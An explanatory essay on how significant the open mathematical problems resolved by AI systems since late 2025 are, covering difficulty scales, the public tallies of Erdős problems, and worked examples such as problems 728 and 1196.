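# How significant are the open mathematical problems that AI systems have resolved?

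## The question and the main positions

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question to which nobody has published an answer. Since late 2025, AI systems have resolved a large number of them. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The problems range from forgotten questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands, to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in November that Levent Alpöge had used models from the AI company Anthropic to prove it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

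Mathematicians disagree about how significant these results are. Part of the disagreement is about facts: which problems were solved, how hard they were, and how many attempts failed. The rest is about what mathematics is for, which can't be settled by counting solutions.

### What counts as resolving a problem

Many open problems are conjectures, statements that somebody believes but cannot prove. Proving or disproving a conjecture resolves it, and the shortest way to disprove one is often to find a counterexample. If a conjecture covers all sets of numbers, one set that violates it is enough.

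Resolutions can also be incomplete. Erdős's sum-product conjecture holds, roughly, that if you form all the sums and all the products of the members of a set of numbers, at least one of the two collections must be very large. In 2026 four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, found a set of real numbers for which both collections grow more slowly than expected, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. This refutes the conjecture for real numbers, but the whole-number case remains open.

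Other partial results are bounds, proved limits on how large or small a quantity can be. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives an example he has followed since 1998. Suppose a quantum computer can answer some yes-or-no question about its input after looking at q pieces of that input. An ordinary computer that can toss coins might need as many as q<sup>k</sup> looks, and the problem was to find k. In 1998 researchers knew only that k was between 2 and 6, and by the last few years they had narrowed the range to between 3 and 4. Each of these improvements was a theorem, but the problem stayed open until a result that OpenAI released in October 2026 raised the lower limit to essentially 4.

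A problem can also be listed as open when it has already been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a language model's solution to problem 333 on Bloom's list of Erdős problems. He and his friend Liam Price believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

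Much of the checking of AI-generated proofs now happens in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Even the fact that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3 has to be checked, an example from Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. If the check succeeds, the conclusion follows as written, but the statement in the code may not match the original problem. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed the match for the results OpenAI released that October.

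A bare report that AI has solved an open problem leaves out how hard the problem was, how much effort it had received, and how much the answer matters. Problems rank high on one of these measures and low on another more often than one might expect.

Difficulty is the distance between the techniques people already have and the ones an answer needs. It has no upper limit, and some questions are undecidable, meaning that no proof can settle them either way from the accepted axioms. Age is a poor guide to difficulty. Mathematicians may have worked seriously on a question from 1966 for sixty years without success, or they may have barely tried it. Some specialists had worked on Erdős's Problem 1196, which dates from 1966, and had begun by translating it into the language of probability. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes how ChatGPT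 solved it without that translation. By contrast, the people who maintain and use the list of Erdős's problems had missed an answer to Problem 333 in his own work. A neglected problem is one that stays open mainly because experts have put so little effort into it. It may still be hard, but there is little evidence either way until someone competent tries.

A problem's consequence, meaning how much its answer would reveal about other questions, is a separate criterion. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a post of 8 September that anyone can generate open problems at will, for instance by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of pi. Hardly any such question is worth attention, because the answer would reveal nothing about anything else. The Unique Games Conjecture is at the other extreme. It implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems,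 even slightly improving on the standard approximate answer is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists.

Most problems fall between a digit of pi and the Unique Games Conjecture in significance, and experts disagree about how much they matter. Bloom sat on the editorial board for a benchmark of open problems built by the research group Epoch AI. In his comments for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, he said each problem should be reasonably difficult and interest at least some mathematicians. He admitted that this sounds like a low bar, but he thought nothing stricter was realistic because tastes differ so widely, both on the board and outside it.

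### Erdős, his prizes and Bloom's website

Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than 1,000 papers and offered cash prizes, from his own pocket, to the first person to solve each of hundreds of problems. According to Nautilus' *Cash for Math*, the prizes ranged from $25 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard he thought the problem was. He made his first major payout in 1974, giving $1,000 to Endre Szemerédi, who decades later won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A small fund has honoured the prizes since Erdős died, and Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017) reported that solvers had claimed only a handful in the previous 20 years.

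The prizes give a rough record of which problems Erdős himself considered difficult or important. They cover only a fraction of what he asked, however, and he scattered the rest through papers and letters, often in ambiguous wording. Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones other people had solved and which everybody had forgotten. In early 2023 he began collecting them for his own use, and he put a couple of hundred online at erdosproblems.com so that he could reach the list from anywhere. (ChatGPT wrote the code for the site. Using it for the mathematics still seemed a distant prospect.)

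Bloom also wondered whether modern techniques, many of them unknown to Erdős, could resolve the more obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that marked the limits of current knowledge. He had to edit as well as collect, choosing the most sensible version of each vague question. The entries record progress in detail. For example, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143* credits three mathematicians with a partial resolution and notes separately that the problem has a formal statement in Lean.

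Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site moved from open to solved. In some cases, the change only recorded that someone had rediscovered or verified an older proof. Bloom then added a comment section, and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it. By August 2026 the site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open. The solved total includes answers from every source, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution alone.

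The list suited AI for reasons largely unrelated to Bloom's intentions. Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arrangement) and graph theory (the study of networks), areas where language models have done comparatively well. The problems vary widely in difficulty and significance, so even a weak system has some chance of solving a few. They were also now all in one place, and AI companies realised that the site "could effectively be a benchmark", as the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine.

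### Three positions

The first position, which dates from early 2026, is that AI was mostly getting easy wins. Tao said this in The Atlantic in February, when the successes were in the "long tail" of obscure problems that few people had tried. Among hundreds of such problems, some can be solved with a published technique and have stayed open only because nobody who knew the technique had tried them. A language model trained on much of the literature can be run on all of them. On this view, the successes are stronger evidence that the problems were neglected than that the system is capable.

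The early evidence fitted the view that the problems had been short of attention. Barreto and Price had their first undisputed success in January 2026 with Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. In February, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) still described the results as solutions to "a number of minor longstanding problems". Even in May, Castelvecchi judged that the systems were mostly reworking techniques from the existing literature, including in some of Barreto and Price's earlier solutions. Bloom had built his site partly in the hope that the obscure problems would be solved, but he was surprised that the solvers were more often hobbyists and undergraduates with public chatbots than company laboratories with stronger internal models, which is roughly what one would expect if the problems had lacked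 attention.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto held a version of this view. He told Castelvecchi that he was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved so far, and he criticised the hype. He made an exception for Problem 1196, calling that result "reasonably interesting". But he also thought the sceptics were wrong about the future. He thought the systems knew more mathematics than any person and reasoned well, and he was puzzled that they were not already making big discoveries.

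Other mathematicians hold that AI now answers central questions, those whose solution specialists would regard as a major event in their field. Their case begins with OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had refuted Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians examined the proof and rewrote it in a shorter form, published as *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Timothy Gowers, holds a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. He wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that. This is strong testimony because it applies the ordinary standard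 for human work, but it concerns only one paper.

By August, OpenAI had announced a new batch of results, which Henry Yuen (2026) discussed in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. One of them answered a question he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Yuen wrote that he liked Erdős problems, but that the earlier announcements had not affected him personally, and that he had not heard of one famous conjecture until AI disproved it. The new results answered questions whose importance he felt "in my bones". His reaction illustrates that how central a problem seems depends on who is judging it.

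Aaronson made the broadest claim of this kind on 7 October, the day after OpenAI released 372 results at once. He said the day of the release was surely one of the biggest in mathematical history. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. Another result from his field shows that coin-tossing adds no power to computers with very little memory, which few experts doubted but a whole subcommunity had been trying to prove. A third settles a question about building quantum operations that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. None of these problems had been neglected. But Aaronson warned that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

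That warning is close to the main point for people who hold the third position. They say that a count of solved problems measures the wrong thing. On 11 September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration, signed by him and 24 other Fields medallists, that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could rarely reach one without the other. An AI system can produce the solution without anyone gaining the insight. In a post the day before, Tao (2026) had compared mathematics to a children's game in which the flag is captured and the goal scored, but without the lessons, collaborations and new questions that the slow route used to produce.

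Others share Tao's view. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers can be useful but are not the goal of academic mathematics. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports the same sentiment "echoing throughout the mathematics community".

This third position is compatible with the second. The medallists say in their opening lines that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but they object to treating those solutions as the measure of progress. The long-tail view does conflict with the view that AI now reaches central questions, largely because the long-tail view describes early 2026 and the other describes later months. At least some of the people who held the long-tail view have since changed their assessment, most clearly Tao. In February he was talking about easy wins, but on 8 September Tao (2026)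 wrote that AI tools had "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas of mathematics.

In his October slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) maintains that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after massive spending on computation. He also cannot say where the boundary lies between the problems AI can solve and those it cannot because, as he wrote in September, the technology changes too quickly and the companies do not disclose their failures.

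## Scales for grading difficulty and significance

Mathematics has no official scale for grading how difficult an open problem is or how much its solution matters. The schemes now in use come from a benchmark, an AI laboratory, Erdős's cash prizes, the standards of journals and, most recently, language models.

Some schemes grade a problem before anyone has solved it. Excitement about the solution can't inflate these grades, but they may turn out to be badly wrong. Other schemes grade a problem after it has been solved. The graders can then read the proof, but they may underrate the problem because the answer now looks obvious. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't replace either kind of judgement. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof can pass such a check without being new or significant.

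### Epoch AI's four tiers

Epoch AI's benchmark is called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board reviews them for notability. The board consists of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis. Relying largely on the board's opinions, Epoch AI places each problem in one of four tiers:

- Moderately interesting: somebody posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has connections to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
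- Solid result: a strong specialist would be content if problems like this one were typical of their own work. People outside the subfield would probably not engage with it much.
- Major advance: the median person in a broad area, such as number theory or graph theory, would take note and would probably make time to understand at least the outline of the solution.
- Breakthrough: the median mathematician in any area would want to know about the result. It would be a candidate for one of the best of the year in all of mathematics.

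The lowest tier mostly depends on a problem's age and the past effort to solve it, which anyone can look up. The other three are predictions about how an audience will react. None of the four definitions mentions difficulty, but Epoch AI screens for it earlier by accepting only problems that have resisted serious attempts. In his comments for Epoch AI, Romik calls the open status of these problems "a strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. Treating open status as a signal is reasonable for a list chosen this way, but it would not be for everything on Bloom's website.

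Epoch AI assigns each problem a tier in advance. When more than one tier seemed plausible, it chose the lower, because downgrading a problem after somebody had solved it would be disappointing. This guards against inflated grades but not against other misjudgements. Bloom notes that mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was, and have often found out when somebody produced a surprisingly simple proof. He expects he may have to revise some of his own estimates in the same way.

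Litt says he does not care for some of the problems on the list, though he defers to the specialists. He also thinks that "beat this record" problems can only really be judged in retrospect, since a new record may come from a new idea or just from more computing power. Epoch AI marks these problems as solved once the record is broken, regardless of how.

The tiers also cover a narrow kind of mathematics, because a computer must be able to check each answer. Most of the problems therefore ask for a concrete object or an algorithm. Romik notes that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit this format but a proof would not. Some of the problems probably have no solution of the required form, so their tiers describe the value of solutions that don't exist. Epoch AI's rough guess is that this is true of between 10% and 40% of the problems.

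### Google DeepMind's two axes

Google DeepMind's scheme, from early 2026, grades results instead of problems. It came out of the company's work on Aletheia, an AI agent that drafts a proof, then checks and revises it until it either accepts the proof or gives up. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) worried that very few people can judge a given result and that many have reasons to exaggerate. AI companies are the obvious example, but the paper adds that mathematicians now also get more publicity if they overstate AI's contribution to their work.

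Their remedy borrows from the standard levels for self-driving cars. A letter records how much of the mathematics the AI did. H means that people produced the core of it and the AI helped with things like literature searches or routine proofs. C means that both sides contributed something essential. A means that the AI generated the core content without essential human intervention, although people may still have posed the question, corrected minor inaccuracies and written the paper. A number then records significance:

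| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for PhD students |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but too slight for a paper by a professional |
| 2 | Publication grade | Good enough for a reputable, peer-reviewed research journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

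The team graded its own results after the fact, and modestly. It gave Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 an A0, and its solution to problem 1051 an A1. The highest grade for autonomous work was an A2, for a paper that calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry. As far as the team knew, no autonomous result by anyone had come close to level 3. OpenAI announced its unit distance result about three months later.

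Level 2 is the scale's weak point because it doesn't distinguish very minor papers from extremely influential ones, a range that includes the vast majority of what professional mathematicians write. The team made it that wide on purpose, to avoid disputes about how to rank human work, and warns readers not to take an A2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. The criterion also changes from how hard a proof would be for a student at level 0 to how a journal would treat it at levels 2 and 3.

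The letter grades are also awkward when a conversation with an AI system leads a mathematician to the key idea but the system contributes no actual mathematics. The work gets an H, even if the research would never have happened without the conversation.

Feng and colleagues also report how much computation Aletheia used before it found a solution, which is closer to a direct measure of difficulty. They tried Aletheia on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Every solution it proposed took more computation than problem 1051 had, and one took far more than any earlier problem. This measure doesn't depend on human opinion, but it only shows what was hard for one system. Even for that system the comparison is rough, because the team had changed the underlying model between the two sets of problems.

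### Prizes and journals

Erdős set the prizes for his problems before anyone had solved them, so hindsight could not affect the amounts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that each amount reflects Erdős's own view of the problem's "importance and/or difficulty". The prizes are therefore hard to use as a scale, because a large one could mean either. Each amount is also one man's guess, made decades ago. Bloom recently picked 68 conjectures for a benchmark of the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open. His selection includes many problems with large prizes and many with none, and it omits some with large prizes.

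The journal test is whether a human author could get the result into a leading journal. Bloom used a version of it in advance to choose problems for his list. A problem qualified if its solution, whichever way the answer went, would interest many people in the field and would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. He calls this a very personal and subjective judgement. Gowers applied the test afterwards, in his verdict on the unit distance paper. The two uses differ slightly because Bloom was grading questions and Gowers was grading a proof. An important question can have a slight answer, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of theirs may.

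Journals also have different criteria, and good journals in different fields are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues think mathematicians nearly all agree on which five general journals are the best, and that a list of any other length would be disputed. The test is therefore fairly clear for those five journals but vague below them.

A proof is also less publishable if someone else has already solved the problem, though this doesn't make it any easier to find. One of the First Proof problems had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and Aletheia found a correct proof. The DeepMind team says it would have considered this proof worthy of publication if three mathematicians had not already solved the problem. The team still wrote the proof up separately because the method was different.

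Proper refereeing is more informative than one expert's guess about what a journal would do, but it is slow. In the second round of First Proof, thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions without knowing who had produced them. Each submission had two or three referees, who considered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that this gives more nuanced verdicts than a pass or fail, but the verdicts are still subjective, and the organisers have to repeat the review for every new system.

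### Rankings by language models

Language models can grade far more problems than any editorial board. The ranking in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is based on judgements by several families of models, which compared problems two at a time and chose the more important one. A statistical model combines these judgements into one order, with full weight for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.95 for the Chinese GLM models and 0.90 for DeepSeek's. ProofAtlas describes these weights as modelling choices and the ranking as "not an expert consensus".

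Importance here covers the significance of a resolution, how central the problem is to its field, its reach into other fields, its scholarly and historical fame, its wider recognition, and its scientific or practical impact. It does not include difficulty. Fame counts directly and probably also indirectly, because the models learned about these problems from the same literature, and a problem that people write about constantly will tend to look important.

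To estimate the uncertainty in its ranking of 1,273 problems, ProofAtlas refitted the ranking 1,000 times on resampled sets of comparisons. This shows how much a problem's rank depends on which comparisons were included, but it can't detect a bias that all the models share.

Ranks stay fixed within each edition, and solved problems keep their old ranks, so nobody can demote a problem after AI solves it. The current edition is dated 6 October 2026, the day OpenAI released its 372 results. Leech and colleagues used the ranking to describe that release and counted apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 problems. The count suggests that the release was not confined to obscure questions, though mathematicians might not choose the same 500.

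Comparable lists exist for single fields. *TCS500 benchmark*, by Koucký and Rozhoň, lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, and includes a top 50, a top 100 and a top 200. Problems solved after that date stay on the list. But Koucký and Rozhoň could already see some of the solutions when they published it, so hindsight may have influenced what they included.

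### Four results on the same scales

All of these schemes mix difficulty, neglect and consequence to some extent. Problem 1089 was neglected and easy. Two mathematicians answered it in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had posed it. Problem 397 dates from 1980 and is nearly identical to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. After several cases like these, Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

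A modest solution can still lead to further research. The solution to Problem 1051 rated only an A1, but a group of mathematicians generalised it, with help from AI, into a research paper that the DeepMind team graded C2.

The unit distance conjecture, problem 90 on Bloom's list, had received a great deal of attention. Bloom says its refutation added deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to the tools that combinatorialists use. The problem's difficulty is less clear. Decades of failed attempts suggest that it was very difficult, but the proof relied on existing techniques, so the answer may have been easier to reach than anyone thought.

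The table applies the scales to four results. Grades marked "inferred" come from comparing the scale's published definition with what is known about the result, not from the people who run the scale.

| Result | Earlier effort | Epoch AI tier | DeepMind grade | Leading journal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 728 | Little (inferred) | Below the lowest tier (inferred) | A1 (inferred) | No (inferred) |
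| Problem 1196 | Some specialists had worked on it | Moderately interesting (inferred) | A2 (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Problem 90, unit distances | Numerous papers and partial results | Major advance (inferred) | A3 (inferred) | Yes, according to Gowers |
| Riemann hypothesis | Heavy, since 1859 | Breakthrough (inferred) | C4 (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |

The grades for problem 728 are the least certain. They are based on the assumption that it resembled the other early successes. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of those were obscure problems, solved by slightly modifying well-known techniques. If two independent teams turned out to have worked on problem 728, it could move up into Epoch AI's lowest tier.

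Problem 1196 could arguably be a "solid result". Litt described it as "reasonably interesting", which could fit either that tier or the one below, so it goes in the lower one, following Epoch AI's practice. For the same reason, problem 90 is not in the top tier, although it might well have been a candidate for one of the best results of the year. Problem 90 is graded A because Epoch AI counts the result among AI's autonomous contributions, and 3 because of what Gowers said about the *Annals*.

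The Riemann hypothesis gets a C because, according to djbinder, Alpöge worked with the models rather than simply handing them the problem. Its 4 is the easiest grade in the table to defend, because Feng and colleagues suggest the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples of level 4, and the Riemann hypothesis is at least as famous as either.

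## Public tallies of AI contributions to Erdős problems

The main public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems is a wiki that Tao started after AI activity on Bloom's website picked up in late 2025. It sorts each contribution by how much people did and by whether comparable work was already in the literature. Any careful person can keep such a record, but judging how much a result matters takes an expert.

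### The wiki's categories

In three of the categories, the wiki labels the human involvement "non-significant". An entry is "AI standalone" if nobody has found comparable earlier work, "AI alongside literature" if somebody found such work after the AI produced its answer, and "AI building on literature" if people knew about the earlier work beforehand. Entries with "significant" human involvement count as human–AI collaboration, regardless of the literature. The remaining categories cover narrower kinds of help, such as searching for old papers or formalizing a proof by translating it into Lean.

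Jiang and colleagues, whose senior authors include Tao, counted the entries in September 2026:

| Category | Different problems | Rows in the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | 61 |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 |
| Formalization | 184 | 185 |
| Rewriting | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | 3 | 3 |

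There are two counts because the same problem can have several rows in one category. For example, the 61 rows under AI standalone concern 57 problems. According to a notice on the wiki, its data stop at 30 June 2026 and nobody updates it any more, so these final figures leave out everything AI companies have announced since.

Adding up either column would count some problems more than once, because a problem can appear in several categories, for instance when one person used AI to find a proof and another used it to write that proof in Lean. The 57 is not a count of solved problems, since the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

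The categories also don't reflect a problem's importance. An autonomous refutation of a conjecture that specialists had worked on for decades belongs in the same category as an autonomous answer to a question that nobody had worked on.

The wiki is more informative about novelty. In the first three categories, where AI did nearly all the work, about half the rows (63 of 124) are in the two categories that involve comparable earlier work. The true share could be higher, because somebody may still find older papers for entries now listed under AI standalone. In January 2026, Neel Somani used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 281, a question in number theory. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Somebody then found an earlier solution, so the entry no longer belonged on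 the list of problems without one. Tao considered the AI's proof "rather different", so the model had probably not just copied an old argument.

### Answers that were already in print

Much of this concern with earlier literature comes from an episode in October 2025. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used the model to find solutions to nine more problems.

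Sellke's post about this accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom replied that it was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom had not known about. On his site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked for a published solution and not found one.

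The finds were still useful. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, point out that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that other people had already solved. For several months, finding these existing solutions was also AI's main contribution to the list. By February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to "solved", mostly through literature searches. Such searches show skill at finding papers but are little evidence that a model can do new mathematics.

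Problem 333, which Barreto and Price thought they had solved that Christmas, is a different case because the model did write a proof. A set of whole numbers has density zero if its share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows, as happens with the square numbers. The problem is whether, for every such set A, there is a set B with far fewer than √N members up to N such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B.

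The √N comes from counting pairs. A set with about √N members has on the order of N pairs, so it has at most about N sums, roughly enough to cover every number up to N. The question is whether a far smaller set is always enough if you only need to cover a sparse set. In their 1977 paper, Erdős and Donald Newman proved that a far smaller set is enough for the squares. Another theorem in the paper implies that it isn't enough for some sparse sets, so the answer is no. *Problem #333*, a copy of the entry on Bloom's site, notes that Erdős and his co-author Ronald Graham seem to have overlooked this.

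Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. According to Quanta Magazine, it was the second time this had happened to him. The case also shows that novelty has little to do with importance in these claims. Nobody thought Problem 333 was particularly important. People were excited because a language model might have solved it first, and the 1977 paper ruled that out.

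Problem 397 concerns the number of ways to choose half the members of a group, which is 2 for a group of two, 6 for a group of four and 20 for a group of six. The problem is whether two collections of these numbers, with no number used twice, can have the same product in only finitely many ways.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* records that Somani used ChatGPT to find a formula that gives infinitely many solutions. Each solution multiplies the numbers of ways to choose half of several groups. The first has groups of 4, 12 and 98 on one side and groups of 6, 8 and 100 on the other. The groups of 4 and 12 give 6 × 924, which is 3.96 times the 20 × 70 given by the groups of 6 and 8. The number for a group of 100 is also exactly 3.96 times the number for a group of 98, so the two sides are equal.

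Anyone can check this answer, but it was not new in any strong sense. Somebody had already asked the question on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, and Noam Elkies had replied with another way of constructing solutions. It is unclear whether his method gives infinitely many, though Bloom thinks it can. The near-identical question in China's 2012 olympiad selection test weakens the result more. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, identifies it as the third problem on the first day. This limits how hard the problem can be, since the examiners expected at least some school students to solve it within hours. The model may also have seen a solution during training, though nobody has shown that it did.

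### Problem 728

On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. The problem is to determine how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. It is trivial to make the excess huge by choosing very large a and b, so the version they solved requires both to be smaller than n by a fixed proportion.

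The answer is that the excess can be as large as any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n. More precisely, if you name two positive constants, there are infinitely many examples in which the excess lies between those two multiples of log n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains the proof, which has three main steps:

1. Take n to be 2m, b to be m and a to be m + k, so that the excess is k. The condition then becomes that one binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from m + k, must divide another, the number of ways to choose m things from 2m.
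2. Check this one prime at a time. A 19th-century theorem by Ernst Kummer says that the number of times a prime p divides the second coefficient is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. It is therefore enough to find an m that produces plenty of carries in every small prime base, provided that none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime.
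3. Count the values of m between some large M and 2M that fail either requirement. There are too few of them to fill the range, so at least one suitable m exists.

Erdős had already used a similar strategy, and so had the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who showed that for any fixed k, m + k divides the second coefficient for almost every m. The new proof lets k grow with m and handles a more complicated divisor. After seeing an early version of Sothanaphan's account, Pomerance extended his own work to get similar results. Tao noticed that the AI's argument could give a much larger excess than the proof claimed, and others modified it to solve Problems 729 and 401. An expert who had taken an interest in Problem 728 could probably have solved it.

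Sothanaphan describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The system combined GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic that produced the proof in Lean. "On its own" here means that Barreto, who operated both, supplied no mathematical ideas, although he chose the problem and how to present it. He and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was open, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were.

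Forum users searched for an earlier solution and found none, so the decisive objection to 333 didn't apply. The objection that the problem was easy still stood. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of open problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. Liu likewise calls 728 minor and says it could be solved with known methods.

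### Problem 1196

Three months later, Price entered Problem 1196 into GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing its history, and a single prompt was enough to solve it. The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes or {6, 10, 15}. A set's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members n. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that any excess of the score over 1 shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows.

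This was one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets, according to Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). In his doctoral thesis, Lichtman had proved another Erdős conjecture, that the primes have the highest score of any primitive set. He had also tried to solve this problem, but could only bring the limit down to about 1.399.

Tao and his co-authors have since rewritten the proof in terms of random sequences in which each number divides the one before it. Such a sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set, because for any two numbers in the sequence, one divides the other. So if the sequence contains each large number n with a probability of at least about 1/(n log n), the set's score can't be much more than 1.

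The hard part is finding a sequence that hits every number often enough. Earlier work had, in effect, divided by the largest prime factor at every step, which on its own gives a limit of only about 1.78. The AI's proof amounts to choosing the divisor at random from the number's prime factors and their powers, with larger primes more likely. This small change removes the loss. Its underlying formula was well known in related areas of mathematics, but nobody had explicitly used it for primitive sets.

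Tao said people had missed it because they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he said the problem was perhaps easier than expected and that there had been "some kind of mental block". So unlike 728, the problem had received real effort, but that effort may have made it look harder than it was.

The approach used in the solution also settled three more open conjectures about primitive sets and gave shorter proofs of two known theorems, including Lichtman's. Someone else used it to solve Problem 858. Tao thought it was too early to judge the solution's long-term significance, but it had already led to more than most Erdős problems had by then.

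*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) is hard to fit into the wiki's categories. It attributes the first proof of 1196 to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro, and a similar run proved another of the paper's theorems. For a third theorem, people came up with the sequence and suggested two of the supporting results, and the model helped with the rest. People also wrote and checked all the final proofs. This took substantial work, as Lichtman described the model's raw output as "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. The label "AI standalone" is fair for the discovery of the 1196 proof, but it leaves out most of the work that made the proof useful to other mathematicians.

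### Does the tally show progress?

Through the spring of 2026, most of the successes on the wiki were like Problem 728 rather than Problem 1196. Liu reports that mathematicians generally regard the January results as relatively easy to obtain. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American in February that Erdős problems are mostly individual questions whose answers don't necessarily have broader implications. Carlo Pagano, who had worked on several of them with Google DeepMind, wanted to see AI tested on problems of wider interest.

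Bloom has himself criticised the use of his site as a benchmark. He and Adamczewski argue in their paper on his list of 68 selected problems that the problems on the site differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had put into them. Many of the ones AI solved had been forgotten until the site popularised them. A rising count could therefore mean that AI is getting better, or only that more people are giving it easy problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that the problems are not drawn from all fields of mathematics, so even real progress on them might not carry over to other fields.

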